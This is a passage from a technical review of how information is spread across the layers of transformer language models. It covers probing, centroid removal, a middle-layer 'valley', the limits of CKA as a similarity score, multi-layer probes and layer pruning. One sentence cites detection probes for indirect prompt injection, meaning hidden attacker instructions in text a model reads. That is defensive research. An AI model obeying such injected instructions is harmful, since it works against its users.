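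The difference between joining and averaging makes sense because joined vectors preserve word order, which averaging mostly discards. Twins have the same part of speech in each position, whereas paraphrases express the same content in a different order.

It also suggests that the high syntactic similarity in the first layers may not depend on the model having analysed the sentences' structure. Nouns tend to have embeddings near those of other nouns, and twins often have the same function words in the same places, so joining six such vectors could be enough to group sentences by template. The early layers encode parts of speech, but the score doesn't show whether they encode a sentence's grammar in any deeper sense.

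#### Removing grammar or meaning

For each template, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of sentences that follow it. The meanings of these sentences differ, so the average, or *centroid*, should mostly reflect what the template contributes. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's six translations, which have different words and grammar but the same content. They then removed a centroid S from a sentence vector X by subtracting the part of X that points along it:

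X − (X·S / |S|²) S

The result is at right angles to S. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

Removing a sentence's own syntactic centroid greatly reduced the similarity between twins, and removing its semantic centroid greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Removing centroids from unrelated sentences generally had less effect. Together, the two centroids accounted for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length in the central layers, so the vectors also encode much that neither centroid captures.

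When the researchers then removed the meaning centroid, the similarity between syntax twins barely changed, but removing the grammar centroid clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases. They interpret this asymmetry as a sign that grammar depends less on meaning than meaning does on grammar.

Their probes don't show the same asymmetry. One was a linear classifier that identified a sentence's template. The other measured how often a sentence's own paraphrase was among the three closest to it by cosine similarity. The table gives the score at the best layer in each case.

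| Test and removal | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, nothing removed | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| Template, meaning removed | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| Template, grammar removed | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Paraphrase, nothing removed | 85% | 91% | 55% |
| Paraphrase, meaning removed | 66% | 66% | 42% |
| Paraphrase, grammar removed | 90% | 92% | 64% |

Removing the grammatical part of the vectors made paraphrases easier to find in all three models. This makes sense because a sentence and its paraphrase have different structures by design, so the grammatical part makes their vectors less similar.

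The drop in the neighbour-based score could come from how the paraphrases were made. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" became a passive sentence about rules, and "We should fairly distribute the tasks", which has the same template, would probably become a passive sentence about tasks. If sentences with the same template tend to get paraphrases with the same structure, grammar helps determine the neighbours in both sets. Removing grammar would then lower the score even if meaning didn't depend on it. Acevedo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the probe results fit it better than they fit the asymmetry.

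The collapse in template accuracy shows that the classifier depended on the centroid directions, but not that the altered vectors contain no information about grammar. The researchers trained the classifier on unaltered twins and did not retrain it after the removal. The removal also depends on knowing the correct template, because each sentence loses the direction of its own template. Someone who knew the 96 centroids could therefore recover the template by looking for the centroid at right angles to the altered vector.

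Very early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, the syntactic centroid accounted for up to about half of the squared length, while the semantic part grew gradually later. This matches the early rise of inflection in Li and Subramani's checkpoints.

### Facts and harder concepts

In *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), Jin and colleagues extended layer-by-layer probing from grammar to facts, emotions and reasoning. They reported that probes could solve simpler tasks from shallow layers but generally needed deeper layers for more complex tasks. This resembles the finding that harder cases of verb agreement need more of BERT's layers.

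Later results make it harder to assign a fact to a depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed with school science questions that a fact can be readable long before the model has turned it into a word. "Difficulty" also has several possible causes. A statement may need deeper layers because it requires more reasoning, because attention has to combine information from more tokens, or because its wording gives a probe fewer shortcuts.

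### A valley in the middle layers

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a model's vectors reflect what a sentence means or merely which words it contains. Their test uses sets of three sentences:

- Anchor: "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes"
- Paraphrase: "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes."
- Distractor: "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes."

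The distractor has nearly the same words as the anchor but a different meaning. With a, p and d for the three vectors, scaled to length 1, a layer passes if

|a − p| < min(|a − d|, |p − d|)

so the anchor and its paraphrase must be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time.

The researchers used 4,752 image captions from the SugarCrepe++ benchmark and 125,000 sets built from 5,000 factual statements in CounterFact. They tested ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, as well as two models adapted for embeddings. One of these two, KaLM, is a version of Gemma 3 in which each token can attend to the whole text.

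Probes generally did better on averaged token vectors than on last-token vectors. The success rate with averaged vectors often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, while the rate with last-token vectors typically stagnated or rose slowly in those layers. Instruction tuning made little difference up to about the middle of the model but helped in later layers.

Some of the failures are inevitable in the earliest layers. One CounterFact anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". The anchor and the distractor both end in "from", so their last-token vectors are identical before any attention. Averaging can also make different sentences indistinguishable. "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" and "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake" contain the same words,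 so their average embeddings are the same. These examples don't explain why performance gets worse again in the middle of the network.

The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually names someone else, but they still struggled with captions that differed only in a colour, a size or a relation.

#### The wording fades too

Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear map from each layer's hidden states back to the model's input embeddings, and checked whether the nearest embedding belonged to the correct token. Accuracy was high in the first layers, lowest around the middle, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end. This suggests that the middle layers had not simply kept too much of the wording, because a probe should then have been able to read the words there easily.

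The probe's map started as the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, and training adjusted it from there. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the map has about 17 million adjustable values, while 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens provide only 150,000 examples. The probe may therefore have had trouble recovering the word from layers that encode it in different directions from the embedding, even if the encoding was still linear. This could be one reason why Li and Subramani, whose probe did not use the input embeddings, found a steadier decline.

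Rizwan and colleagues then used each layer's vectors for standard embedding tasks. For text classification, retrieval, sentence similarity and deciding whether two texts match, performance rose from the early layers, fell at intermediate depths and recovered near the top. It stayed flat for reranking search results and generally improved with depth for clustering. The best layers were usually among the last few, though often not the last.

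They place the valley at 40% to 60% of the model's depth, which would be roughly layers 13 to 19 in a 32-layer model. There, the vectors are poor predictors of both wording and meaning. The valley coincides with the dip in prompt entropy and the start of the recovery, but entropy can't be the whole explanation, because KaLM had a similar valley even though its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth.

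Similar wording also affects the results of editing a model. After Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B, the model's most likely next token changed for 57% of unrelated prompts worded like an edit and 49% of unrelated prompts worded differently. The gap is consistent with wording having an effect, but the large number of changes in both groups is at least as striking.

### Are the middle layers the richest or the poorest?

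Rizwan and colleagues present the valley as a correction to the view that intermediate layers give the best representations, but their results partly fit that view. Like Skean and colleagues, they showed that some layer before the last usually does best, and a layer 90% of the way through a model is still intermediate. Their results do conflict with those of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found that performance on embedding tasks peaked in the middle half of the network, and with those of Acevedo and colleagues, who found the clearest similarity between paraphrases in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3.

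The choice of model probably explains some of it. When Acevedo and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemma 3 12B, the similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-7B, then fell to its lowest value in any layer. The other two models had no such minimum. Three of the six models that Rizwan and colleagues tested are versions of Gemma 3 12B. Two groups therefore found a dip in the same model using different sentences and measures, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the triplet test. The embedding tasks also showed a dip in Llama 3.2, so the effect isn't limited to Gemma.

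Pooling, the way a researcher combines token vectors into one, might seem a better explanation. In the middle layers, the starting token's very long vector could dominate an average. If it is 500 times longer than each of the 19 other token vectors in a sentence, the average points in almost the same direction for every sentence. With perpendicular token vectors, the averages of two unrelated sentences would have a cosine of about 0.9999. Averages that include the starting token could therefore do badly in only these layers and recover when the long vector shrinks.

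However, this can't explain Gemma's dip in the experiment by Acevedo and colleagues. They averaged only the last three tokens, which leaves out the starting token, and they clipped extreme coordinates. It also doesn't explain the poor results of the token-identity probe, which took one position at a time. It could still be the explanation for Llama, and repeating the triplet test without the starting token would be an easy check.

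The studies also test for different amounts of meaning. A layer can score well with the paraphrases if it gives them roughly the same neighbours as the originals, and encoding the topic well may be enough for that. The triplets test whether a layer distinguishes open pizza boxes from closed ones, so a layer could do well on the first test and fail the second. This can't be the full explanation either, because the valley also appeared in ordinary text classification, where the topic matters most.

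Whether a valley appears may depend on the tasks and the probes. Skean and colleagues used 32 embedding tasks, including clustering and ranking, which showed no valley in the later study. Rizwan and colleagues used probes that were linear or relied on distances, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained small neural networks for their grammar and meaning tasks and saw accuracy level off around the peak in intrinsic dimension. The layers in the valley might still encode the information in a form that a linear probe can't use.

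The evidence suggests that in some decoders, especially Gemma 3, word identity and sentence meaning are both hard to read with simple methods in a range of layers near the middle. These layers don't lose information in general, since Li and Subramani could read inflection from the middle layers of every model they tested. Running the triplets and the embedding tasks on DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2-7B would test whether those models lack such a range, as the paraphrase results suggest.

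### How this compares with BERT

In both kinds of model, surface information is easiest to read near the input, and information that depends on the whole sentence tends to become readable later. Acevedo and colleagues consider their results to partly confirm the pipeline described in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, in which grammar comes before meaning. However, only a fairly weak form of this order recurs. Their syntactic score was already high in the first layers and hardly changed afterwards, so grammar has no separate stage that ends when meaning begins. The same overlap between grammar and meaning led Niu and colleagues to question the pipeline in BERT.

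BERT's order within grammar doesn't recur, at least in GPT-2, where phrases and sentence structure seem to develop together. The last layers also differ, because BERT's rebuild the word at each position while a decoder's predict the next word. This readily explains why the similarity between paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3 drops at the last layer, since two sentences with the same meaning can need different continuations.

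The training objective does not explain what happens to word identity as well. Judging by the small models that Voita and colleagues trained, a BERT-like model should lose the current word and then recover it, while a decoder should lose it steadily. But Li and Subramani found the steepest loss of lexemes in the BERT-like models, and Rizwan and colleagues found a partial recovery in decoders. Size may explain the first result, since the encoders had at most 418 million parameters and the large decoders had billions, and wider vectors give a linear probe more dimensions to use. The second result is harder to dismiss, although the probe's reliance on input embeddings may account for some of it.

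It is also unclear whether next-token training predicts the valley. KaLM has a valley despite full attention and further training on sentence similarity, but it started as Gemma 3 and may have inherited it. Training a model of the same size from scratch with BERT's objective would show whether the valley appears without next-token training.

Some differences between BERT and decoder-only models come from the attention mask rather than the training objective. BERT can encode the right sense of "bank" at that word even when "river" comes later. A decoder can do this only at "river" or a later token, so a probe applied only to "bank" will not find the right sense at any layer, although the model may still interpret the sentence correctly.

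## How far a similarity score shows that two layers hold different information

A similarity score can't show whether two layers encode the same properties. Two layers can score almost 1 even when a probe can read a property from only one of them, and they can score 0 even when every property is equally easy to read from both.

### A high score can hide new information

Suppose that each text's vector in layer A is either (9.95, 0) or (−9.95, 0), equally often. All the variance, about 99, is then in the first coordinate. Layer B has the same first coordinate, but its second is 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. Half the subjects are plural, so the second coordinate has a variance of 1, and it is independent of the first.

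The cosine between a text's two vectors is √99/√100, or 0.995. CKA weights each direction by its variance, which makes the new feature count for even less:

CKA = 99² / (99 × √(99² + 1²)) = 0.99995

A linear probe for plural subjects is right half the time on layer A, which is chance, and every time on layer B.

Neighbour overlap can also miss a feature that one layer has and the other lacks. Suppose layer A's variance came from 99 independent directions with a variance of 1 each, and layer B had the same directions plus one more with the same variance. Cosine and CKA would both be about 0.995, and in a sample of 2,000 texts, each text would keep roughly nine of its ten nearest neighbours.

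Useful features in real models can be about this small. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to tell true answers from hallucinated (false or unsupported) ones in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random true one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The direction from the average true answer to the average hallucinated one accounted for less than 3% of the variance, but scoring texts only by their position along it gave an AUROC of 0.834. If a layer added this whole direction to the stream and changed nothing else, its output would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.985 with the previous layer's.

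### A low score can hide the same information

Rotating layer B by 90 degrees turns (x, y) into (−y, x). The cosine between each text's old and new vectors is exactly 0. The old probe reads the second coordinate, which now holds x instead of y, so its accuracy falls to chance. A retrained probe reads the first coordinate with its sign flipped and is right every time. Probing studies train a new probe for each layer, so they would report the same accuracy before and after the rotation.

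Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, point out that this holds for any rotation or shift, even when the probe's training penalises large weights. CKA ignores rotations as well, so it would correctly be 1 here. But stretching can mislead CKA in the same way. If layer B's first coordinate shrinks to a variance of 1 and its second grows to 99, the CKA with the original is

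CKA = (99 + 99) / (99² + 1²) = 0.02

and a retrained linear probe, with no penalty on its weights, can still read both features perfectly.

### What does follow from a score

CKA and CCA do have an exact connection to linear probes. Harvey and colleagues start from a target, which is one number for each text, such as 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. They fit the best linear readout of this target from each layer and take the dot product of the two lists of predictions. The result is large if both layers predict the target strongly and in the same way. They then average over random targets that are uncorrelated from text to text:

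average agreement = E⟨Xw, Yv⟩ / √(E⟨Xw, Xw⟩ · E⟨Yv, Yv⟩)

where X and Y are the two layers' matrices, w and v are the fitted weights, and E is the average over targets. If the fitting penalises only large weights, this is exactly linear CKA. If it is ordinary least squares, with no such penalty, it is the version of CCA that averages the squared correlations.

This explains why the plural feature barely affects CKA. Under the weight penalty, predictions shrink with the variance of the feature they rely on, so the readout of plurals is 99 times weaker than that of the first coordinate. For plurals alone, the agreement between layers A and B is zero, because layer A predicts nothing. But CKA is an average over targets, so one target with no agreement hardly changes it. The random targets are also quite unlike grammar or meaning, and resemble the random labels that Hewitt and Liang used as a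 control.

Harvey and colleagues also define a worst case, the target on which the two layers' readouts agree least. Typical samples have more texts than dimensions, so there is always a target that one of the layers can't predict at all, and the worst case isn't much help. Choosing a target in advance is more useful, and they suggest doing this to test specific hypotheses. They also prove that if the Procrustes distance (the distance left after the best rotation) is small, the two layers' readouts are close on average. Readouts that are close on average don't necessarily imply a small Procrustes distance, but they do when the layers have a low participation ratio.

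| Result | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 1 for every text | The vectors differ only in length | Properties that only the lengths encode |
| Cosine of 0 | Each vector is at right angles to its counterpart | Whether probes do equally well |
| Linear CKA of exactly 1 | One layer is a rotated, shifted and rescaled copy of the other, so linear probes do equally well | Whether later layers use the two copies in the same way |
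| Linear CKA of 0.99 | The directions with the most variance largely match | Any property in the other directions |
| Linear CKA of exactly 0 | No property is perfectly readable from both layers with linear probes | Properties that are partly readable, or readable only by non-linear probes |
| CCA of 1 in every direction of both layers | An invertible linear map connects the layers, so linear probes without a weight penalty do equally well | How many examples a probe needs |
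| Neighbour overlap of 1 | A classifier that takes a vote among the same number of nearest neighbours gives the same answers | Whether linear probes do equally well |

The CCA result is the most useful of these for probing, but it holds only if there are more texts than dimensions and the correlations cover every direction in which either layer varies. For example, layer A varies in only one direction, so its CCA with layer B is 1 even though layer A lacks the plural feature. A mean correlation just below 1 isn't enough either. With 4,096 dimensions, the mean can be 0.999 even if four directions have no counterpart in the other layer, and a probe can read a yes-or-no property from just one direction.

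#### Measuring what one layer adds

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define the quantity that a similarity score leaves out. They first choose a family of probes V, for example all linear ones. The uncertainty H_V(Y | A) is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any probe in the family can reach on property Y from layer A. The usable information that layer B adds to layer A is then

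I_V(B → Y | A) = H_V(Y | A) − H_V(Y | A, B)

In the plural example, layer A leaves one bit of uncertainty and layers A and B together leave none, so B adds one bit to A. A adds nothing to B.

Whether two layers hold different information depends on which probes are allowed. If any probe is allowed, a layer's output can't contain information that was missing from its complete input. Layer B's plural feature must then come either from other token positions, through attention, or from something in layer A's vectors that a linear probe couldn't read. The vectors in the toy layer A contain nothing of that kind, so only attention could have supplied the feature.

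Almudévar and Ortega also prove that representational similarity guarantees similarity on every task that depends on the input, but that similarity on one task doesn't guarantee representational similarity. For example, two layers could both encode that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter and have nothing else in common. The guarantee for every task requires perfect equivalence, meaning that neither layer has information about the input that the other lacks, so it doesn't cover two layers with a CKA of 0.99995.

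The definition of usable information also applies to *stitching*, in which a researcher trains a map from one layer's hidden states to another's and runs the rest of the model on the result. Any increase in prediction error over the original model measures the usable information that the mapped states lack. Success in one direction shows only that the first layer's states contain the information the rest of the model uses from the second layer's, so the researcher has to test both directions.

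### Reconstructing a layer from known properties

Ordinary probes and similarity scores are hard to compare because accuracy and variance have different scales. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, connect the two by running the probe backwards. Their *encoding probe* predicts the hidden states from known properties of the input:

1. Describe each token by sets of features, such as its part of speech and depth in the sentence's grammatical tree (syntax), or a vector representing the word regardless of context (lexicon).
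2. Fit a linear regression with a weight penalty that predicts the hidden state from all the features.
3. On new data, compute the unexplained variance, which is the squared prediction error divided by the total variance of the hidden states.
4. Remove one set of features, refit, and see how much the unexplained variance rises. The rise is what that set explains beyond all the others.

In layer B of the toy example, the two features together explain all the variance, and removing the plural feature leaves 1% unexplained. Removing it changes nothing for layer A. The ordinary probe's accuracy differs by 50 percentage points between these layers, but CKA and cosine similarity hardly change because the feature makes up only 1% of layer B's variance.

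Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast in wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 transformer layers. In a version they fine-tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from the top layers with reasonable accuracy. But removing the phonetic features from the encoding probe barely affected how well it reconstructed those layers, while removing the speaker's identity left almost all the variance unexplained. A CKA score between two of these layers would therefore mostly reflect how similarly they arrange the speakers, and could stay high even if one layer no longer encoded speech sounds.

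High probe accuracy doesn't imply that a property explains much of the variance either. In the original wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with only 70.3%, yet phonetic features explained more of the variance than speaker identity did.

In BERT, syntactic and lexical features each explained some variance that the other did not. This is evidence against the idea that probes can decode grammar from BERT only by identifying the words. The lexical features explained more than the syntactic ones at every layer, but part of that difference may be due to the size of the feature sets. When Shen and colleagues cut the lexical set from 100 numbers to 25 in wav2vec2, its contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. They consider it more reliable to compare the same features across models than to compare different features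 with each other.

Running an encoding probe on two layers would show which properties explain more or less of the variance in one layer than in the other, and could therefore have affected the similarity score. Properties that explain little variance would still need an ordinary probe. An encoding probe shows only associations, and it can't attribute variance to a property that the researcher left out.

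Shen and colleagues tested speech models and relatives of BERT but no decoder-only models, where outlier directions could be a problem. In the middle layers of GPT-2 or Pythia, one direction dominates the hidden states. Unless the researcher first removed that direction or rescaled the coordinates, an encoding probe would mostly show which features predict where a token's hidden state falls along it.

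### Do several layers beat the best one?

If two layers hold different information about a property, a probe trained on both should predict it better than a probe trained on the better layer alone. The gain is an estimate of Almudévar and Ortega's added information, and it doesn't depend on a similarity score. The comparison has to be with the better layer, because a gain over the worse one may only show that it was a poor choice.

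Many studies run this risk because they use the last layer by default. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that moving the probe improves results in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Probing the normalised vectors that enter the feed-forward step 60% of the way through the model gave better results than the usual choice on 21 of 24 tasks.

#### Hallucinations

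Lee, Seo and Lim compared the best single layer's probe with an average of several layers' probe predictions, using three models and three datasets. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer's hidden state for the last token of an answer. Their method, LayerMix, averages the predictions of the five probes that do best in cross-validation on the training data. It outperformed the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The reported gains range from 0.0004 to 0.0086 AUROC, although the breakdown by model shows no gain above about 0.005.

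| Layers read | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last | 0.918 |
| Middle | 0.941 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Five best, averaged | 0.954 |
| Five chosen for diversity, averaged | 0.944 |
| All, averaged | 0.944 |
| One early, one middle and one late, joined into one vector | 0.870 |

The five best layers usually formed a continuous block, such as layers 17 to 21 in Qwen2.5-7B. One would expect these layers to be very similar, yet they worked better together than layers chosen to be different. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because a varied set also includes weaker layers, which count equally in the average. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that dissimilar layers are better to combine.

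Averaging out noise could explain the whole gain. If the probes' scores are normally distributed, going from 0.952 to 0.954 requires the gap between the average scores of true and hallucinated answers to grow by about 1.2% relative to the noise. Averaging five probes achieves this if only 3% of each probe's noise variance is independent of the other probes' noise.

Some of that noise might come from the layers themselves, in which case combining them would add usable information. The rest comes from training each probe on a limited number of examples. Averaging several probes trained on different samples from a single layer would help separate the two sources. Lee, Seo and Lim attribute the benefit to lower variance, and say the main practical advantage is not having to know the best layer in advance.

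The joined vector scored only 0.870, evidently because the signal was harder to find with three times as many weights to fit. The three layers can't contain less information together than separately, since a probe could ignore two of them. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports a smaller drop. Its probes detect whether a model has read text containing hidden instructions from an attacker. Joining three adjacent layers lowered the average AUROC of a linear probe from 0.964 to 0.956, and non-linear probes did worse than the linear one.

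#### Whether a model needs a tool

The gains look much larger in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave models tasks ranging from simple sums to questions about invented events, and recorded which ones each model failed without a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. They then trained a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict these failures from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, and tested it on 2,250 others.

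| Model | All layers joined | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

The joined layers beat the better of the two single layers by 0.024 to 0.033 in every model. Sun and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across the network. However, they did not compare the joined layers with the best single layer in the whole network. In the hallucination experiments, the best layer beat the middle one by 0.011, so the choice of layer could account for part of the gain from joining layers.

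The joined probe may also score higher because it is larger. For Qwen3-4B, it has 94,720 weights, while the single-layer probe has 2,560. Extra weights don't always help, as the experiments on hallucinations and hidden instructions show, but they also change the effect of the weight penalty. If all 37 hidden states of Qwen3-4B, counting the embedding, were identical, the joined probe could split each of the single-layer probe's weights into 37 equal parts and make the same predictions. The sum of squared weights, and therefore the penalty, would be 37 times smaller, so the joined probe could score higher without any new information.

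Sun and colleagues report one default penalty for the whole study, which they tuned on joined layers. Making it ten times stronger lowered the joined probe's AUROC for Qwen3-4B from 0.948 to 0.935. If the single-layer probes used the default too, it may have been too strong for them. Tuning the penalty separately for every layer and comparing the best single-layer result with 0.948 would show how much of the gain from joining layers remains.

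#### A more elaborate probe

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, compared using several layers with using the best single layer. In four language models, using several layers increased the area under the precision-recall curve by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. This measure depends on how common the positive cases are, so these gains aren't directly comparable with differences in AUROC.

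One probe predicts whether a model can answer a question correctly. It takes hidden states from an early, a middle and a late layer, combines them with a small transformer, and passes the result to a three-layer classifier. Training also uses altered versions of the questions and hidden states, and penalizes the probe if its confidence rises as the alterations get larger.

This is the best evidence here that distant layers complement each other, but the probe's design makes it hard to interpret. The probe's transformer has nothing to combine when it is given only one layer, so the single-layer version may lose useful capacity as well as the other layers' information. Other parts of the design mattered about as much, or more in the case of Qwen3-4B, where using a single layer lowered the score from 79.47 to 77.59 and dropping the confidence penalty lowered it to 74.19.

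Elaborate combinations of layers don't always outperform a single layer, either. Lee, Seo and Lim tested another probe that learns how much weight to give each layer. It reached an AUROC of 0.928, below the 0.952 of a linear probe on the best layer. They used ready-made true and false answers, whereas Luan and colleagues predicted the model's own success, so the useful information may be spread across more layers in Luan and colleagues' task.

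#### Choosing layers for a draft model

Goel and colleagues computed the CKA grids of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which show compartments, for work on *speculative decoding*. In this technique, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. The more predictions the large model accepts, the faster it produces text. In the EAGLE3 method, the draft model also takes as input hidden states from three of the large model's layers, by default one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end.

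Instead of using this default, Goel and colleagues searched for the set of layers whose joined vectors have the highest matrix-based entropy, meaning that their variance is spread over as many directions as possible. In a second version, they searched only the layers at which the CKA pattern changes sharply, to favour variety. They trained a draft model for each set and counted the tokens produced per pass of the large model. The averages here are calculated from their results for Qwen3-4B in four settings, which differ in how many tokens the draft model proposes and how randomly the large model chooses tokens.

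| Layers the draft model reads | How they were chosen | Tokens accepted per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | last layer | 4.07 |
| 0, 1, 35 | lowest entropy | 4.10 |
| 2, 18, 33 | EAGLE3 default | 4.25 |
| 28 | highest entropy, one layer | 4.28 |
| 6, 28, 35 | entropy and CKA | 4.29 |
| 23, 35 | highest entropy, two layers | 4.33 |
| 5, 23, 35 | highest entropy, three layers | 4.34 |

The best set beat the default by 1.6% to 2.2%, depending on the setting. Both sets have three layers and need the same number of weights to combine them, so the size of the draft model can't explain this difference.

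But beating the default doesn't show that the layers complement each other, because layer 28 alone did slightly better than the three default layers. Going from the last layer to layer 28 added about 5%, while going from layer 28 to the best set of three added about 1.3%. Choosing a good layer therefore mattered more than using several, as Goel and colleagues also conclude.

CKA was also a poor guide to useful combinations. The set of layers chosen using CKA did worse than the set chosen by entropy alone in all four settings, and hardly better than layer 28. Adding layers 0 and 1 to the last layer gained less than 1%, although the first layers and the last are usually among the least similar in a model. Layers can therefore differ a great deal in ways that don't help the draft model.

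In Llama-3.1-8B, the set of layers ranked best by entropy did about 1% worse than the default, and one layer did about as well as three. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the high CKA between Llama's layers, which would make the choice of layers matter less. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on a comparison of two models and on CKA scores computed from only 32 rows. With so few rows, even unrelated layers can score highly.

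#### A more direct test

These experiments suggest that probes often predict a property slightly better from several layers than from one, but most of the experiments don't isolate the cause. A more direct test would measure, for every pair of layers in one model, how much a probe gains from reading both layers instead of only the better one. The researcher would tune the weight penalty separately for each probe and average the results over several training samples. As a control, the researcher would repeat the procedure with two copies of the same layer, since the second copy adds no information. Plotting the gains against the similarity scores would show how well similarity predicts whether two layers complement each other.

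The answer would apply only to the properties tested. In the toy example, a probe for the first coordinate does no better with layers A and B together than with either one alone, because both layers already encode that coordinate perfectly. Only a probe for plural subjects would show that the layers hold different information.

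## Whether layers with similar hidden states can be removed

Engineers who want a smaller, faster model often delete whole layers, and many choose which ones by comparing the hidden states before and after each layer. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives from the residual stream, so deleting a layer just leaves out its update. If the update is small, the next layer gets almost the same input as before, and the model's output should hardly change.

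The usual score is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output, averaged over many tokens:

score(l) = 1 − average of cos(h(l − 1), h(l))

A layer with a score near 0 barely turns the vectors, so it is the first to go.

### The early results in favour

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, named this score Block Influence and deleted the layers where it was lowest. When they removed 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 55.0% to 52.2%. (Their main results table shows an even smaller drop, to 54.7%.)

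Removing layers can barely change multiple-choice accuracy while making results on other tests much worse. Removing 27% of Llama-2-7B lowered its MMLU score by 1.4 points, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a version of the same model with lower-precision weights, deleting 5 of the 32 layers left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 43.17%, while perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42. A multiple-choice test only requires a model to rank the right option highest, so a model can pass it after losing much of its ability to write.

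In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to blocks of neighbouring layers. They deleted the block with the smallest angle between its input and output, then "healed" the model with a little fine-tuning. Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half of its layers before its MMLU accuracy fell to chance level. The limit was about 35% for Mistral-7B and 20% for the Qwen models. Accuracy on maths word problems and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell with any amount of pruning. They concluded that the shallow layers probably store knowledge, while the deeper ones matter for reasoning.

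It isn't clear how much the similarity score contributed to these results, because deleting the deepest layers except the last, without using the score, worked nearly as well after healing. The score also tends to pick out deep layers as removable for a reason unrelated to their usefulness. Even in an untrained model, the growth of the residual stream should make the hidden states of adjacent layers more similar in deep layers than in early ones.

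### Deleting and swapping single layers

Deleting each layer in turn is another way to find out which ones a model needs. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and changes to the middle layers had the least effect. These figures are for single tokens. If each token has a 95% chance of staying the same, independently of the others, a 20-token answer has only a 36% chance of being unchanged.

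Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's performance. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is an extension of the embedding, which is consistent with the unusually large change that GPT-2's first layer makes to the vectors. Choosing which layers to remove by their similarity score would also keep the first layer, in agreement with these results.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. If f and g are the updates that the two layers compute, the three versions of the model produce:

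- original: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))
- swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))
- first layer deleted: h + g(h)

The swapped model still applies both updates, though each layer computes its update from a slightly different input. When neither layer depends much on the other's update, their order hardly matters.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with probes and counts of neurons to propose four stages:

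| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining neighbouring tokens into words and names | The first layer is indispensable, and early attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Building features such as a word's sense in context | A probe for word sense becomes more accurate and peaks in the middle layers, but the output step still gives uncertain predictions there |
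| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are densest about 85% of the way through |
| Residual sharpening | Removing features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress particular tokens multiply near the end, and the feed-forward outputs get longer |

The results of deleting and swapping layers support a division into a beginning, a middle and an end, but the boundary between the second and third stages depends entirely on the other evidence. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. The published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2025), renames the last stage "residual calibration" and calls the scheme a hypothesis rather than a framework.

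### A layer with a tiny score can be indispensable

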